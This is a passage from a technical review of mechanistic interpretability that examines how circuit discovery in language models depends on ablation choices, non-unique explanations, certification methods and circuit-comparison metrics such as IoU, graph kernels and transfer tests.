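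The circuits may still share a common core. When Méloux, Portet and Peyrard varied several settings at once for the same task in GPT-2 small, their 330 circuits together used only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges. The most common edge, from the MLP block in layer 10 to the output, appeared in 91.5% of the circuits, but the fiftieth most common appeared in fewer than half. Their overlap measure counts every edge equally, so the researchers leave open the possibility that the important edges are stable and the minor ones vary.

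Researchers already knew that a fixed circuit's score depends on how it is tested. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two had used the same ablation procedure. They then retested the IOI circuit, for which Wang and colleagues had reported a faithfulness score of 87%. Wang and colleagues had ablated whole heads; ablating edges instead raised the score substantially. The score fell when the ablated heads were filled with activations from a single altered prompt rather than an average, and also when ablation was applied at every token position. Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below zero. For edges at specific positions, the test that best fits the original hypothesis, the median score was well over 100%.

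The share of the full model's logit difference that a circuit recovers depends on whether the averaging over prompts comes before or after the division. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got much higher scores by dividing first. Miller and colleagues also found that scores for the middle half of individual prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, so a circuit that matches the model on average may fail to match it on many prompts.

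Even when a model is built from a known program, its correct circuit can depend on the ablation method. Miller and colleagues examined this using Tracr, which compiles a written program into a transformer's weights. One Tracr model outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". The program uses one of the model's edges, from the input to an attention head, only to carry token positions. Positions are the same in every prompt, so replacing the edge's value with its value on another prompt changes nothing, and the edge does not belong in the circuit under that ablation. Setting the value to zero removes the position information, so the edge does belong under zero ablation. Earlier researchers had scored three automated search methods against the zero-ablation circuit, although the methods used values from other prompts, and all three seemed to fail. All three recovered the circuit perfectly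 once Miller and colleagues made them work on edges and scored them against the circuit for the ablation they used.

They conclude that the choice of ablation is part of the task's definition. Testing an IOI circuit with zero ablation checks whether it includes the components that predict that a name comes next, while mean ablation assumes this prediction is already made. Two circuits found with different ablations may therefore both be correct, but for different tasks.

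Later work has mostly responded by standardizing these choices. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark with a standard set of models, fixed altered inputs for the interventions, and public leaderboards that score submissions on a private test set. This makes scores comparable, but the ranking of circuits may still change with the ablation. The choice of ablation also matters outside language models. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) studied a model of the fruit fly's motion vision whose wiring follows the fly's real connections. The model is small enough to ablate every type of connection and compare the measured effects with EAP's estimates. The rank correlation was 0.87 when EAP estimated the effect of the same ablation, but only 0.13 when EAP estimated the effect of setting connections to zero and the experiment used averages.

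### Many valid explanations of one tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a single explanation would remain if researchers agreed on a method and used unlimited prompts. They borrowed the question from statistics, where a parameter is identifiable if enough data would determine its value. They trained small networks on Boolean functions, which have few enough inputs to test them all, and enumerated every candidate explanation, so neither sampling error nor an incomplete search could affect the results.

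They followed two strategies that researchers use on large models:

- Circuit first ("where-then-what"): find the subgraphs that reproduce the network's behaviour by themselves, then look for an algorithm that each one could be carrying out.
- Algorithm first ("what-then-where"): write down candidate algorithms, then look for parts of the network that correspond to each algorithm's variables. The test is causal abstraction, which requires that changing a variable in the algorithm and changing the corresponding activations in the network have the same effect on the output.

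Their smallest example is a network trained on XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The circuit-first strategy found 85 circuits that give the right output for all four input combinations. These circuits had an average of 535.8 interpretations each, which makes about 45,500 explanations of the same network. The algorithm-first strategy did not find a single explanation either, because more than one algorithm passed the causal test and a single algorithm could correspond to different parts of the network.

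A network that one can check by hand shows where such numbers come from. Let the inputs be $A$ and $B$, and let there be three hidden neurons, where ReLU replaces negative values with zero:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(A+B), \qquad h_2 = h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(A+B-1)$$

The network answers 1 if $h_1 - 2h_2 - 2h_3$ is above 0.5. On the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11, $h_1$ is 0, 1, 1, 2, while $h_2$ and $h_3$ are both 0, 0, 0, 1. The network therefore gives the correct answers, 0, 1, 1, 0. Setting $h_3$ to zero makes the sum on input 11 equal to 2 − 2 = 0 and does not change any answer, so $\{h_1, h_2\}$ is a perfect circuit. $\{h_1, h_3\}$ and the whole network are also perfect circuits.

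A single circuit can also be interpreted in several ways. One can read $h_1$ as "A or B" and $h_2$ as "A and B", which makes the answer "or, but not and". One can also call a low value of $h_1$ "true" and read the neuron as "neither A nor B". Making this choice for each of the two neurons gives four readings of the circuit. These are only rewordings, and some of the 45,500 explanations may be too, in which case the total overstates the disagreement. But a reading such as "count the ones, and answer yes if there is exactly one" is a different algorithm, and it also passes the causal test if the count can correspond to all three neurons together.

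Interventions do rule out some claims, such as the claim that $h_2$ alone carries "A and B". If so, the algorithm implies that on input 11, setting $h_2$ to 0, its value on input 01, should change the answer to 1. The answer stays at 0 because $h_3$ is still active. The circuit $\{h_1, h_2\}$ was perfect in isolation, but it gives a wrong prediction about the full network.

### Whether one explanation is needed

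Méloux, Maniu and colleagues ask whether anyone needs a unique explanation. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict the network's behaviour and change it as they intend, even if a second explanation does the same. If understanding requires a unique explanation, the field needs stricter criteria than it has. They also point to a framework from cognitive neuroscience for validating an explanation against several kinds of criteria at once.

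Even under the pragmatic view, researchers need to know about alternative circuits, because removing one circuit will not switch off a behaviour if a second circuit can do the same job. On this view, two accepted explanations of the same network may differ without either being wrong, so the purpose of comparing them is to find out whether they lead to different predictions about some experiment.

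It is also unclear how far the result extends. XOR has four inputs, while a language task has an enormous number, each of which could rule out a candidate. But a language model also has vastly more subgraphs to rule out. Nobody can enumerate them, so Méloux, Portet and Peyrard interpret their own measurements cautiously. One would expect unstable circuits if several explanations were valid, but noise and approximation error would also produce them. For GPT-2 small, the overlaps between bootstrapped circuits sometimes fell into separate clusters. This might mean the search was jumping between a few distinct solutions, but they note that a handful of edges close to the cut-off could have the same effect.

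### Backup heads and self-repair

Redundancy is one known cause of multiplicity in language models, as with the backup name movers in the IOI circuit. McGrath and colleagues described it more generally in 2023. When they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated, which they called the Hydra effect. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that encourages redundancy by randomly disabling units during training.

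Redundancy makes the discovered circuit depend on the order of the search. Suppose heads A and B can each copy the name. ACDC deletes edges one at a time. If it tests A first, the output doesn't change because B still works, so it deletes A. It then keeps B, because nothing else can copy the name. If it had started with B, it would have kept A. The two circuits are equally faithful but have no copying head in common.

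A method that scores each head while the rest of the network is intact may drop both heads A and B, because removing either one alone has no effect. Denoising would make both look important. Using more prompts would not help with any of this.

It is even harder to decide whether true backup heads belong in the circuit, because they do little until another head fails. The choice depends on whether the goal is to explain what the network does on ordinary inputs or what it would do after damage. Wang and colleagues included theirs, but a team that left them out could have studied the same mechanism equally well.

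### Telling the candidates apart in a tiny network

If several circuits fit, further tests might eliminate some of them. The online post series "Which Circuit is it?" tried this on tiny networks trained on XOR, where one can again list every candidate. Two candidates, numbered 34 and 44, reproduced the network on all four inputs. Neither noisy inputs nor inputs far outside the normal range separated them convincingly. In a network trained with almost no noise, the scores differed more but conflicted, with one candidate holding up better under noise and another on unusual inputs.

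Next, *Poking and Editing the Circuits* changed activations and compared the effect on the candidate circuit with the effect on the full network.

| Where the activation was changed | Normal values | Extreme values |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the candidate circuit | 34 tracks the network slightly better than 44 | most candidates pass |
| Outside it | little effect, so both pass | every candidate fails |

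The extreme values inside the circuit were probably uninformative because the neurons saturate, meaning their output hardly changes once the input is large. The failures outside the circuit are more troubling, since the parts an explanation leaves out should not matter. Candidate 34 did best on average, but according to the post, the gap is too small to settle the choice.

The series then treated each candidate as a single component and patched it between clean and corrupt runs. Several candidates scored perfectly on the tests of sufficiency and necessity. Two further tests covered the rest of the network, in particular whether it could produce the behaviour without the circuit, and candidate 34 alone scored highest on these. This fits the hand-worked example, in which the revealing evidence was a duplicate neuron outside the circuit. But candidate 34 is a set of neurons, and several ways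 of wiring them together still tied on every test. In this very small network, the tests therefore narrowed the choice of neurons but left the choice of edges open.

### Keeping what survives repetition

Researchers cannot list every candidate circuit in a language model, so they usually repeat the extraction and keep what recurs. A milder version uses the variation in edge scores. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard cite 2025 work by Nikankin and colleagues, who used bootstrapping to choose more faithful edges, and suggest penalising edges whose scores vary a lot between prompts. This could penalise an edge whose score varies because it matters only for some sentence patterns, even though it may be a real part of a mechanism that depends on the pattern. Miller and colleagues found evidence that such mechanisms are possible, since the IOI circuit scored consistently higher on one order of the names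 than on the other.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turned repetition into a procedure with a guarantee. It works with any search method.

1. Delete each prompt from the dataset with probability $p_{del}$ and run the search on what is left. Do this 1,000 times.
2. For each edge, estimate the probability that a run includes it.
3. Keep the edge if that probability is above a threshold $\tau$, and exclude it if the probability of leaving it out is above $\tau$. Otherwise abstain, which also keeps it out of the circuit.

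With 99.9% confidence, the decisions on kept and excluded edges are supposed to hold for any dataset that one can reach by adding, removing or replacing at most $r$ prompts, where

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p_{del}} \right\rfloor$$

A run is unaffected if it deletes all $r$ changed prompts, which has probability $p_{del}^{\,r}$. The changes can therefore shift an edge's inclusion probability by at most $1 - p_{del}^{\,r}$. The formula gives the largest $r$ for which a probability above $\tau$ stays above one half.

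The defaults for image models, $\tau = 0.95$ and $p_{del} = 0.6$, give $r = 1$, so the guarantee covers only one change to the dataset. At the same threshold, a guarantee against 59 changes requires each run to delete about 99% of the data, which is practical only with a large dataset. Keeping edges by simple majority means $\tau = 0.5$ and $r = 0$, so the theorem does not guarantee that the circuit stays the same if even one prompt is different.

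The bound also seems to give less protection than the theorem states. If an edge has an inclusion probability of 0.951, one added prompt that always makes the search drop it would lower the probability to 0.951 × 0.6, or 0.57. A second team using that prompt would then abstain on an edge that the first team had kept. The bound does rule out a reversal, in which one team certifies the edge as in the circuit and the other certifies it as out.

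On IOI in GPT-2 small, circuits from plain EAP-IG needed 30% of the model's edges to reach their best accuracy, while certified circuits reached the same accuracy with 12.9%. On sentences unlike those used in the search, the certified circuit needed 49% of the edges and the plain one needed 80%. For the language tasks, Anani and colleagues tuned $p_{del}$ and $\tau$ separately for each task and reported the best setting, so someone with a new task might get worse results. Certification takes only about 2.4 times as much compute as a single search, because the runs can share computations.

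The claim that certified circuits "provably reflect the concept" goes beyond the proof. All 1,000 runs use the same ablation, the same metric and subsets of the same prompts. If the search has a systematic bias, or every prompt comes from the same 15 templates, the resulting artefact will appear across runs and the procedure will certify it. The procedure can also miss redundant heads. If two heads do the same job and the search picks one in half of the runs and the other in the rest, neither reaches the threshold, and the certified circuit contains no head for that job.

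*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) provides a different guarantee. It uses software that verifies neural networks to prove that a circuit remains faithful over continuous ranges of inputs and of patched values. This addresses the ablation problem more directly, since the proof covers a range of replacement values. But according to Anani and colleagues, the exact verifiers restrict the method to small models and simple image datasets. The method can also prove several forms of minimality, meaning roughly that the circuit has no unnecessary parts. A network can still have more than one minimal circuit, as in the hand-worked XOR network, where both two-neuron circuits are minimal.

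### Stability across parts of a task

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, compares circuits without using a cut-off to select edges. A "soft circuit" assigns every edge the average change in performance when that edge is ablated, and Sun compares two soft circuits by the rank correlation of these values. An edge that would fall just below a threshold therefore counts almost as much as one just above it.

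Sun calls a model stable on a task if its soft circuits are similar across subtasks, such as adding short numbers and adding long ones, which is different from repeatability. In Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, Sun extracted a soft circuit for each of the 64 combinations of number lengths from one to eight digits. Linking any two circuits whose correlation was at least 0.6 gave roughly five families. Sums with the longer number first fell into a different family from sums with the longer number second, and the model's accuracy sometimes changed by more than 20 percentage points when the two numbers were swapped. This accuracy gap is some evidence that the families reflect a real difference in how the model adds.

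The number of families depends heavily on the threshold, rising from one at a correlation of 0.4 to 64 as the threshold approaches 1. Similarity above a threshold is also not transitive, so circuit A can be linked to B, and B to C, even when A and C are not similar enough to be linked. The threshold needs a reference point, and the natural one is the correlation between two soft circuits extracted for the same subtask from different prompts. A correlation of 0.6 between subtasks is a large difference if the same-subtask correlation is 0.95, but if it is 0.65, most of the apparent difference could be noise.

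## Comparing circuits by the parts they share

The simplest way to compare two circuits is to list the parts of each and count how many are on both lists. The usual score is intersection over union (IoU), also called Jaccard similarity. For circuits with components $V_1$ and $V_2$ and edges $E_1$ and $E_2$, the two versions are

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{\text{components}} = \frac{|V_1 \cap V_2|}{|V_1 \cup V_2|}, \qquad \mathrm{IoU}_{\text{edges}} = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}$$

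The overlap score is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no parts in common. Comparing edges is usually stricter than comparing nodes, because two circuits can include the same attention heads but connect them differently.

IoU counts a vital edge and a marginal one equally. One can correct for this by giving each edge $e$ a weight $w(e)$, its share of the total absolute effect of all the circuit's edges, and computing

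$$\frac{\sum_e \min(w_1(e),\, w_2(e))}{\sum_e \max(w_1(e),\, w_2(e))}$$

Suppose two circuits have ten edges each and share only one, so their IoU is 1/19, or 0.05. If the shared edge carries 60% of the effect in both, the weighted overlap is 0.6/1.4, or 0.43. If they instead share the nine minor edges and differ in the major one, the IoU is 9/11, or 0.82, but the weighted overlap is 0.4/1.6, or 0.25. Calculating the weighted overlap requires a score for every edge in both circuits. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) suggests a related measure, a weighted graph edit distance, and encourages researchers to publish edge scores with their circuits so that this distance can be calculated.

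### How much two circuits share by chance

If two teams each picked 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads at random, each head on the first list would have a 26/144 chance of being on the second. The two lists would share 26 × 26/144, or about 4.7, heads on average. That gives an IoU of 4.7/(52 − 4.7), or about 0.10. In general, if each circuit contains a fraction $p$ of the model's parts, the IoU expected by chance is about $p/(2-p)$.

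| What the teams draw from | Parts available | Parts in each circuit | Shared by chance | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All heads in GPT-2 small | 144 | 26 | 4.7 | 0.10 |
| Heads in its last five layers | 60 | 26 | 11.3 | 0.28 |
| All its edges, keeping 1% | 32,491 | 325 | 3.3 | 0.005 |
| All its edges, keeping 30% | 32,491 | 9,747 | 2,924 | 0.18 |

An edge IoU of 0.10 is therefore about twenty times the chance level for small circuits and below it for large ones.

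To test whether an overlap is larger than chance, Hanna and colleagues use the hypergeometric distribution. If the model has $N$ parts and the circuits have $K$ and $n$ of them, the probability of sharing exactly $k$ is

$$\frac{\binom{K}{k}\binom{N-K}{n-k}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

The p-value is the total probability of sharing $k$ or more heads. For two sets of 26 heads, the chance of sharing ten or more is about 0.5%, so ten shared heads would count as significant by most standards. But the IoU would be only 10/42, or 0.24, and each circuit would have 16 heads that the other lacks.

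The test also assumes that a random circuit could use any head, which makes it too easy to pass if circuits tend to come from the same layers. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) adds a stricter test that accounts for layers. It also avoids relying on the ratio of observed overlap to chance overlap, which would vary with model size even when agreement is perfect. The study compares the top $\sqrt{N}$ of a model's $N$ heads for each task, so the overlap expected by chance is always about one head. Two identical sets would then score 12 times chance in a model with 144 heads and 32 times chance in one with 1,024.

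The order in which software lists tied components can create overlap between circuits. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* compares the ten highest-scoring heads in an ordinary transformer with those in a version trained so that 75% of its weights were zero. The two sets overlapped heavily when a fixed rule broke ties between heads with equal scores, but much less when the researchers broke ties at random. If many heads tie for tenth place and the program always takes the first on the list, it will tend to take the same ones in both models. Overlap between groups of connections was low, and sometimes close to that of random draws that favoured high-scoring connections.

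### Unrelated tasks as a reference point

Two circuits in one model can overlap far more than chance because both contain parts that the model uses for almost everything. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five models with two to four billion parameters. Each circuit contained the components that ranked in the top 10% on at least half the prompts. With EAP-IG, the circuits for two different tasks had an average IoU of 0.56. The average was only 0.23 between EAP-IG circuits and those found for the same task with another attribution method, relevance patching, so changing the method made more difference than changing the task.

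MLP blocks explain much of this overlap. They made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG circuits in the two Gemma-2 models. Only 26 of Gemma-2-2B's 234 components are MLP blocks, so two sets of 23 drawn at random from those 26 would have an IoU of about 0.79.

Li and Subramani also checked whether each circuit was specific to its task. Ablating a task's own EAP-IG circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. For circuits found with relevance patching, the difference was 5.4 points. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific and overlapped only between closely related tasks, but they were hardly consistent across prompts for the same task. The neurons that recurred in at least half the prompts typically made up about 4% of the circuit for any one prompt.

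Measured overlap also depends on the threshold for including a component. In a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model, *K-MSHC* (2025) found an overlap of about 20% between the heads for grammar and for arithmetic when it included weaker heads, but very little overlap between tasks among the strongest heads. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma-3, *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that the circuits for any two of its rating tasks shared about half or more of their components. In two of the other models it tested, the circuits still shared most of their components but overlapped less in their edges.

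An overlap score is easiest to interpret against a low and a high reference point, both measured with the same model and method. The low one is the overlap between circuits for unrelated tasks, and the high one is the overlap between circuits found by repeating the search on one task. Even circuits for different versions of the same task can score well below 1. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared the top 5% of edges in such circuits and found average IoUs between 0.30 and 0.66, compared with about 0.03 expected by chance.

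### The same heads for two tasks

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compared the IOI circuit with the circuit for the Colored Objects task. The prompt lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. GPT-2 Small does this badly, so they used GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 attention heads. They first reproduced the IOI circuit in that model.

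Merullo and colleagues used path patching to trace the circuits for IOI and Colored Objects. Both circuits begin with duplicate token and induction heads and end with mover heads that copy the answer, but the middle step differs. In IOI, inhibition heads (Wang and colleagues' S-inhibition heads) direct the mover heads away from the repeated name. In Colored Objects, "content gatherer" heads collect information about the object in the question and direct the mover heads towards its colour. When Merullo and colleagues blocked these heads' attention to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about the same as guessing among three colours.

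"Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models" compares GPT-2 Medium's circuits for indirect object identification (IOI) and the Colored Objects task, keeping the 2% most important attention heads at each stage. The circuits share 25 heads. Three inhibition heads and a negative mover head are only in the IOI circuit, and three content gatherer heads are only in the Colored Objects circuit. The intersection over union is therefore 25/32, or 78%, compared with about 4% for random sets of heads of the same sizes.

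GPT-2 Medium got only 49.6% of the Colored Objects questions right, although it always answered with one of the three listed colours. The inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours, so they did not help rule out the wrong ones. Merullo and colleagues used the IOI circuit as a guide and forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover to attend equally to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads gave 81.5%, and changing only the negative mover gave 78.1%.

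The rise in accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers supplied the information about which colours were wrong. The negative mover head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so making it attend to the wrong colours was bound to help. The effect on the mover heads is more informative. The researchers didn't change these heads directly, yet the heads attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer. This is what we would expect from the IOI circuit, and it suggests that the connection between inhibition heads and mover heads works in both tasks.

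The 78% is harder to interpret. It comes from extracting each task's circuit once, at one threshold, and Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no well-defined criterion for including a component. It also covers only attention heads, so the two tasks could use the MLP blocks quite differently. They picked Colored Objects because it seemed to need a strategy similar to the other task's, so the 78% does not show how much two tasks typically share.

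Merullo and colleagues also checked two less similar tasks. The circuit for comparing years shared 3 of its 18 components (16.7%) with the IOI circuit, and the circuit for naming capital cities shared 4 of its 16 (25%) with both of the main circuits. The paper's percentages for these tasks divide by the size of one circuit, while the 78% for Colored Objects divides by the union of the two circuits. Dividing by the union turns the 16.7% into 3/44, or about 7%, so the contrast with Colored Objects is larger than these percentages show.

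The overlap shrank in larger models. Among the ten heads with the largest direct effect on the logits, the two tasks shared five in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But five of the ten IOI heads in GPT-2 XL had the same role on both tasks, four as movers and one as a negative mover. A larger model has more heads that can play a given role, so comparing the circuits by which heads they contain may miss what they have in common.

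### When overlap and faithfulness disagree

Hanna and colleagues tested whether overlap predicts how well one task's circuit performs on another task. For each of nine tasks in GPT-2 small, they took the smallest circuit they had found that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance. They ran every circuit on every task, scaling the results so that a task's own circuit scored 1.

Across all pairs of tasks, overlap correlated strongly with faithfulness, at 0.86 for components and 0.83 for edges. But much of this correlation comes from the extremes, since most pairs had low overlap and almost no faithfulness, while close variants of the year-comparison task had high values of both. In the middle range, overlap predicted faithfulness poorly. The circuit for naming a word's category ("diamonds, and other gems") and the circuit for matching a capital to its country had a component IoU of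 0.58. The category circuit scored 0.61 on capitals, but the capitals circuit scored only 0.2 on categories. Two variants of the year-comparison task had a similar overlap, 0.64, but each circuit worked well on the other's task.

No symmetric score could have predicted both 0.61 and 0.2. The category circuit was much larger, which probably helped it perform other tasks. Hanna and colleagues therefore tried an asymmetric measure, recall, which is the share of one circuit's parts that the other contains. Recall captured the category circuit's breadth but overestimated its similarity to other circuits, including those for year comparison.

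Even within a single task, a circuit can share most of its parts with a reference circuit and still be unfaithful. Hanna and colleagues took the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the components in the hand-made IOI circuit, and its faithfulness was 0%. The equivalent circuit for comparing years reached 51%. For subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuit seemed to fail because it left out the edge from the input to the first MLP block. A missing edge like this barely changes the IoU. The hand-made IOI circuit also contains no MLP blocks, so a circuit can match its heads almost perfectly and still lack something the computation needs.

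### Graph kernels

All these scores require a common list of parts, which two separately trained models do not have. A graph kernel instead measures how many local patterns two graphs share. The Weisfeiler–Lehman kernel starts with a label on every node and, in each round, combines each node's label with those of its neighbours to make a new label. It counts how often each label occurs in each graph, multiplies the two counts and adds up the products.

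Two simplified IOI circuits, X and Y, have heads labelled as duplicate token (D), induction (I), S-inhibition (S) or name mover (N). In circuit X, one D and one I feed an S, which feeds an N. Circuit Y has no D, and its S feeds two Ns. In the relabelling below, each head's brackets contain the labels of the heads it reads from.

| Round | Labels in X | Labels in Y | Sum of products |
|---|---|---|---|
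| Start | D, I, S, N | I, S, N, N | 1 (I) + 1 (S) + 2 (N) = 4 |
| After one relabelling | D( ), I( ), S(D, I), N(S) | I( ), S(I), N(S), N(S) | 1 (I) + 2 (N) = 3 |

The S heads matched at first but no longer do, because only one of them reads from a duplicate token head. The kernel value is 4 + 3 = 7. Comparing each circuit with itself gives 8 for X and 12 for Y, so the normalised similarity is $7/\sqrt{8 \times 12}$, or 0.71. After another round, the name movers stop matching too, because their labels now include the S head's inputs, and the similarity falls to 0.54.

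The calculation does not use head numbers, but it depends completely on the starting labels. If two teams call different kinds of head "name movers", the kernel will count them as matches.

Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri (2026), in *Patch-Effect Graph Kernels for LLM Interpretability*, applied kernels to the results of activation patching in GPT-2 small. Each node in their graphs is the residual stream at one layer and token. They patched every node on 100 pairs of prompts and connected two nodes if their effects rose and fell together across the pairs, keeping the five strongest outgoing edges for each node. They built one graph for each way of altering the IOI prompts and made more by resampling the prompts. They then used a classifier to predict which alteration a new graph came from.

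| Information given to the classifier | Accuracy, first pair of alterations | Accuracy, balanced pair |
|---|---|---|
| Simple features of the prompt text | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Raw patching effects, with no graph | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weisfeiler–Lehman patterns | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Which edges exist, and their signs | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Edges with shuffled endpoints | 0.51 | 0.50 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50. In the first pair, the two alterations left different numbers of each name in the prompt, so a classifier could succeed without any information about the network. Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri therefore added a second pair with equal counts. Classification from the graphs still worked, so the graphs contain information about how the network responds. But it was never clearly more accurate than classification from the raw patching effects. In a harder test with four kinds of prompt,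 the Weisfeiler–Lehman patterns reached 0.71 and the raw effects 0.76. The patterns' accuracy also depended on how the researchers drew the edges. When they used partial correlations to remove shared causes, accuracy on the first pair fell from 0.91 to 0.55.

The experiment provides little evidence about comparing circuits from different models. The starting labels contained the layer and token position, so a pattern could match only in the same place in the same network. Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri also studied DistilGPT-2, a smaller relative of GPT-2, but built and classified its graphs separately. Every graph in the main tests was a resample of one of two underlying cases, so, as they acknowledge, high accuracy does not show that the kernel would recognise a new circuit for the same task. Aljaafari and colleagues have since tested their logical description of circuits against graph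 kernels.

### Counting small wiring patterns

Biologists compare networks by counting motifs, small wiring patterns that occur more often than chance would suggest. There are 16 ways to connect three nodes with directed edges. For each pattern, one counts its occurrences, counts them again in many randomly rewired versions of the network, and computes

$$Z = \frac{\text{observed count} - \text{mean random count}}{\text{standard deviation of random counts}}$$

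The 16 Z-scores form a profile of the network. Z-scores grow with the size of the graph, so profiles are scaled to length 1 before they are compared.

Michael Kenney's *applying network motif analysis to transformer attribution* tests whether small patterns of connections are more common than chance in 99 attribution graphs. Each graph shows how learned features influence one another on a single prompt. The feedforward loop, in which A influences C both directly and through B, was more common than chance in all 99 graphs, with an average Z-score of 25.7. Simple chains were more common than chance in 97% of them.

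The profiles differed little between tasks. Kenney sorted the graphs into nine categories, such as arithmetic, code and safety, and the cosine similarity between categories ranged from 0.90 to 0.998, where 1 means the same profile. No two categories were more similar than randomly grouped graphs. Feedforward loops dominated both when a model worked out the capital of the state containing Dallas and when it refused to explain how to make a bomb. However, 11 of the 16 individual patterns differed significantly in strength across categories. For instance, the chain pattern had a Z-score of 19.4 in the Dallas graph and 7.9 in the refusal graph.

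There is also a problem with the random baseline. Information in these graphs only flows forward, so they cannot contain loops that return to their starting point, and any three fully connected nodes must form a feedforward loop. Kenney states that the random graphs obey the same rule. But he also reports far fewer two-way connections than in the random graphs, which could not happen if the random graphs had none. If the rewiring did allow backward edges, some of the excess of feedforward loops simply reflects the direction of computation in a transformer. (LessWrong, the forum where he posted the analysis, rejected it automatically under its rule against text written with language models.)

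### Same wiring, different computation

Two circuits can have identical wiring but compute different functions. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 it computes "A or B", and with 1.5 it computes "A and B". The two versions have the same nodes and edges, so their IoU is 1, and a kernel or motif count that uses only the wiring cannot distinguish them.

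Negative mover heads present the same difficulty in real models. In GPT-2 small, they lower the logit of the correct name. Merullo and colleagues found one in GPT-2 Medium that lowers the logit of the repeated name, and it contributed more to the right answer than any other head. A kernel that started from the label "negative mover" would match these heads even though they have opposite effects on the task.

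Circuits with different wiring can also perform the same computation. The two perfect two-neuron circuits in the hand-worked XOR network share one of the three neurons they use in total, so their IoU is 0.33. Makou and colleagues report that circuits extracted from rare and common words in language models looked different but performed the same function, a mismatch they call phantom specialization.

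## Testing whether two circuits in one model do the same work

Researchers can test directly whether two circuits do the same work by running each one on the inputs used to find the other. If the circuits carry out different computations, each should do well on its own inputs and badly on the other's. If they only look different, both should perform similarly on either set of inputs.

### How a transfer test works

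Hanna and colleagues ran each task's circuit on every other task. Similarly, a transfer test runs the circuit for each condition of a single task on every other condition. A condition is a set of prompts, such as prompts with rare words or prompts with common words. The accuracies form a table with a row for each circuit and a column for each condition.

Makou and colleagues report a small table of this kind for a copying task in Pythia-160m. The prompt contains five random words followed by a sixth, and later repeats the first five. The model should then output the sixth. One circuit comes from prompts with ten unrelated words between the two appearances of the five-word sequence, and the other from prompts without them.

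| | Prompts without unrelated words | Prompts with unrelated words |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit found without them | 82.7% | 80.4% |
| Circuit found with them | 88.9% | 92.4% |
| Full model | 88.4% | 98.7% |

The circuits should be compared within each column, where both are tested on the same prompts. The circuit in the second row scores higher on its own prompts than on the others (92.4% against 88.9%), but so does the full model. In the left column, it scores six points higher than the circuit found on those prompts. If both circuits were specialised, each would have the highest score in its own column. These results instead suggest that one circuit is better than the other, although their edges overlap by only 0.54.

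High scores everywhere don't prove that two circuits use the same method, because two unrelated methods that both give the right answers would also score high. Researchers can look for differences in method with interchange interventions, in which they patch activations from one condition into a run on the other.

### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Makou and colleagues used both tests to see what happens to circuits when word frequency changes but the task does not. The task, Literal Sequence Copying, is the one in the table, with ten unrelated words in the middle. It has no meaning that could vary with frequency. In the altered prompts, random words replace the second run of five, so the model has nothing to match.

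They sorted words into four bands by frequency in Pythia's training text, from low to very high. The middle of the lowest band is about 2 occurrences per million tokens, and the middle of the highest is 100. They took 703 lowercase words from each band, with the same mix of lengths. For a fifth condition, the control, they drew words from all four bands in proportion to training frequency.

They ran ACDC on five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, under five conditions with three fresh draws of prompts per condition, which produced 75 circuits. They chose one pruning threshold for each model, using the control condition. The four larger models copied correctly at least 92.9% of the time in every band. Pythia-70m copied correctly only 30–67% of the time, so its results are less informative.

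The circuits did differ between bands. In every model, two circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than two from different bands, by 0.013 to 0.032, and the confidence intervals excluded zero. The share of a circuit's edges that appeared in all five conditions fell from 65.5% in the smallest model to 15.4% in the largest. Circuits for rarer words also tended to be bigger in the four larger models, although these differences were not significant after correction for multiple tests. Someone who extracted one circuit for rare words and one for common words from Pythia-1.4b would find an overlap of about 0.37 and could easily conclude that rare words have their own mechanism.

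### Most of each circuit works for every band

The transfer results contradict that conclusion. The accuracies below are averages over all five conditions, so differences in difficulty between bands cancel out.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.795 | 0.763 | 41.7% | 39.4% |
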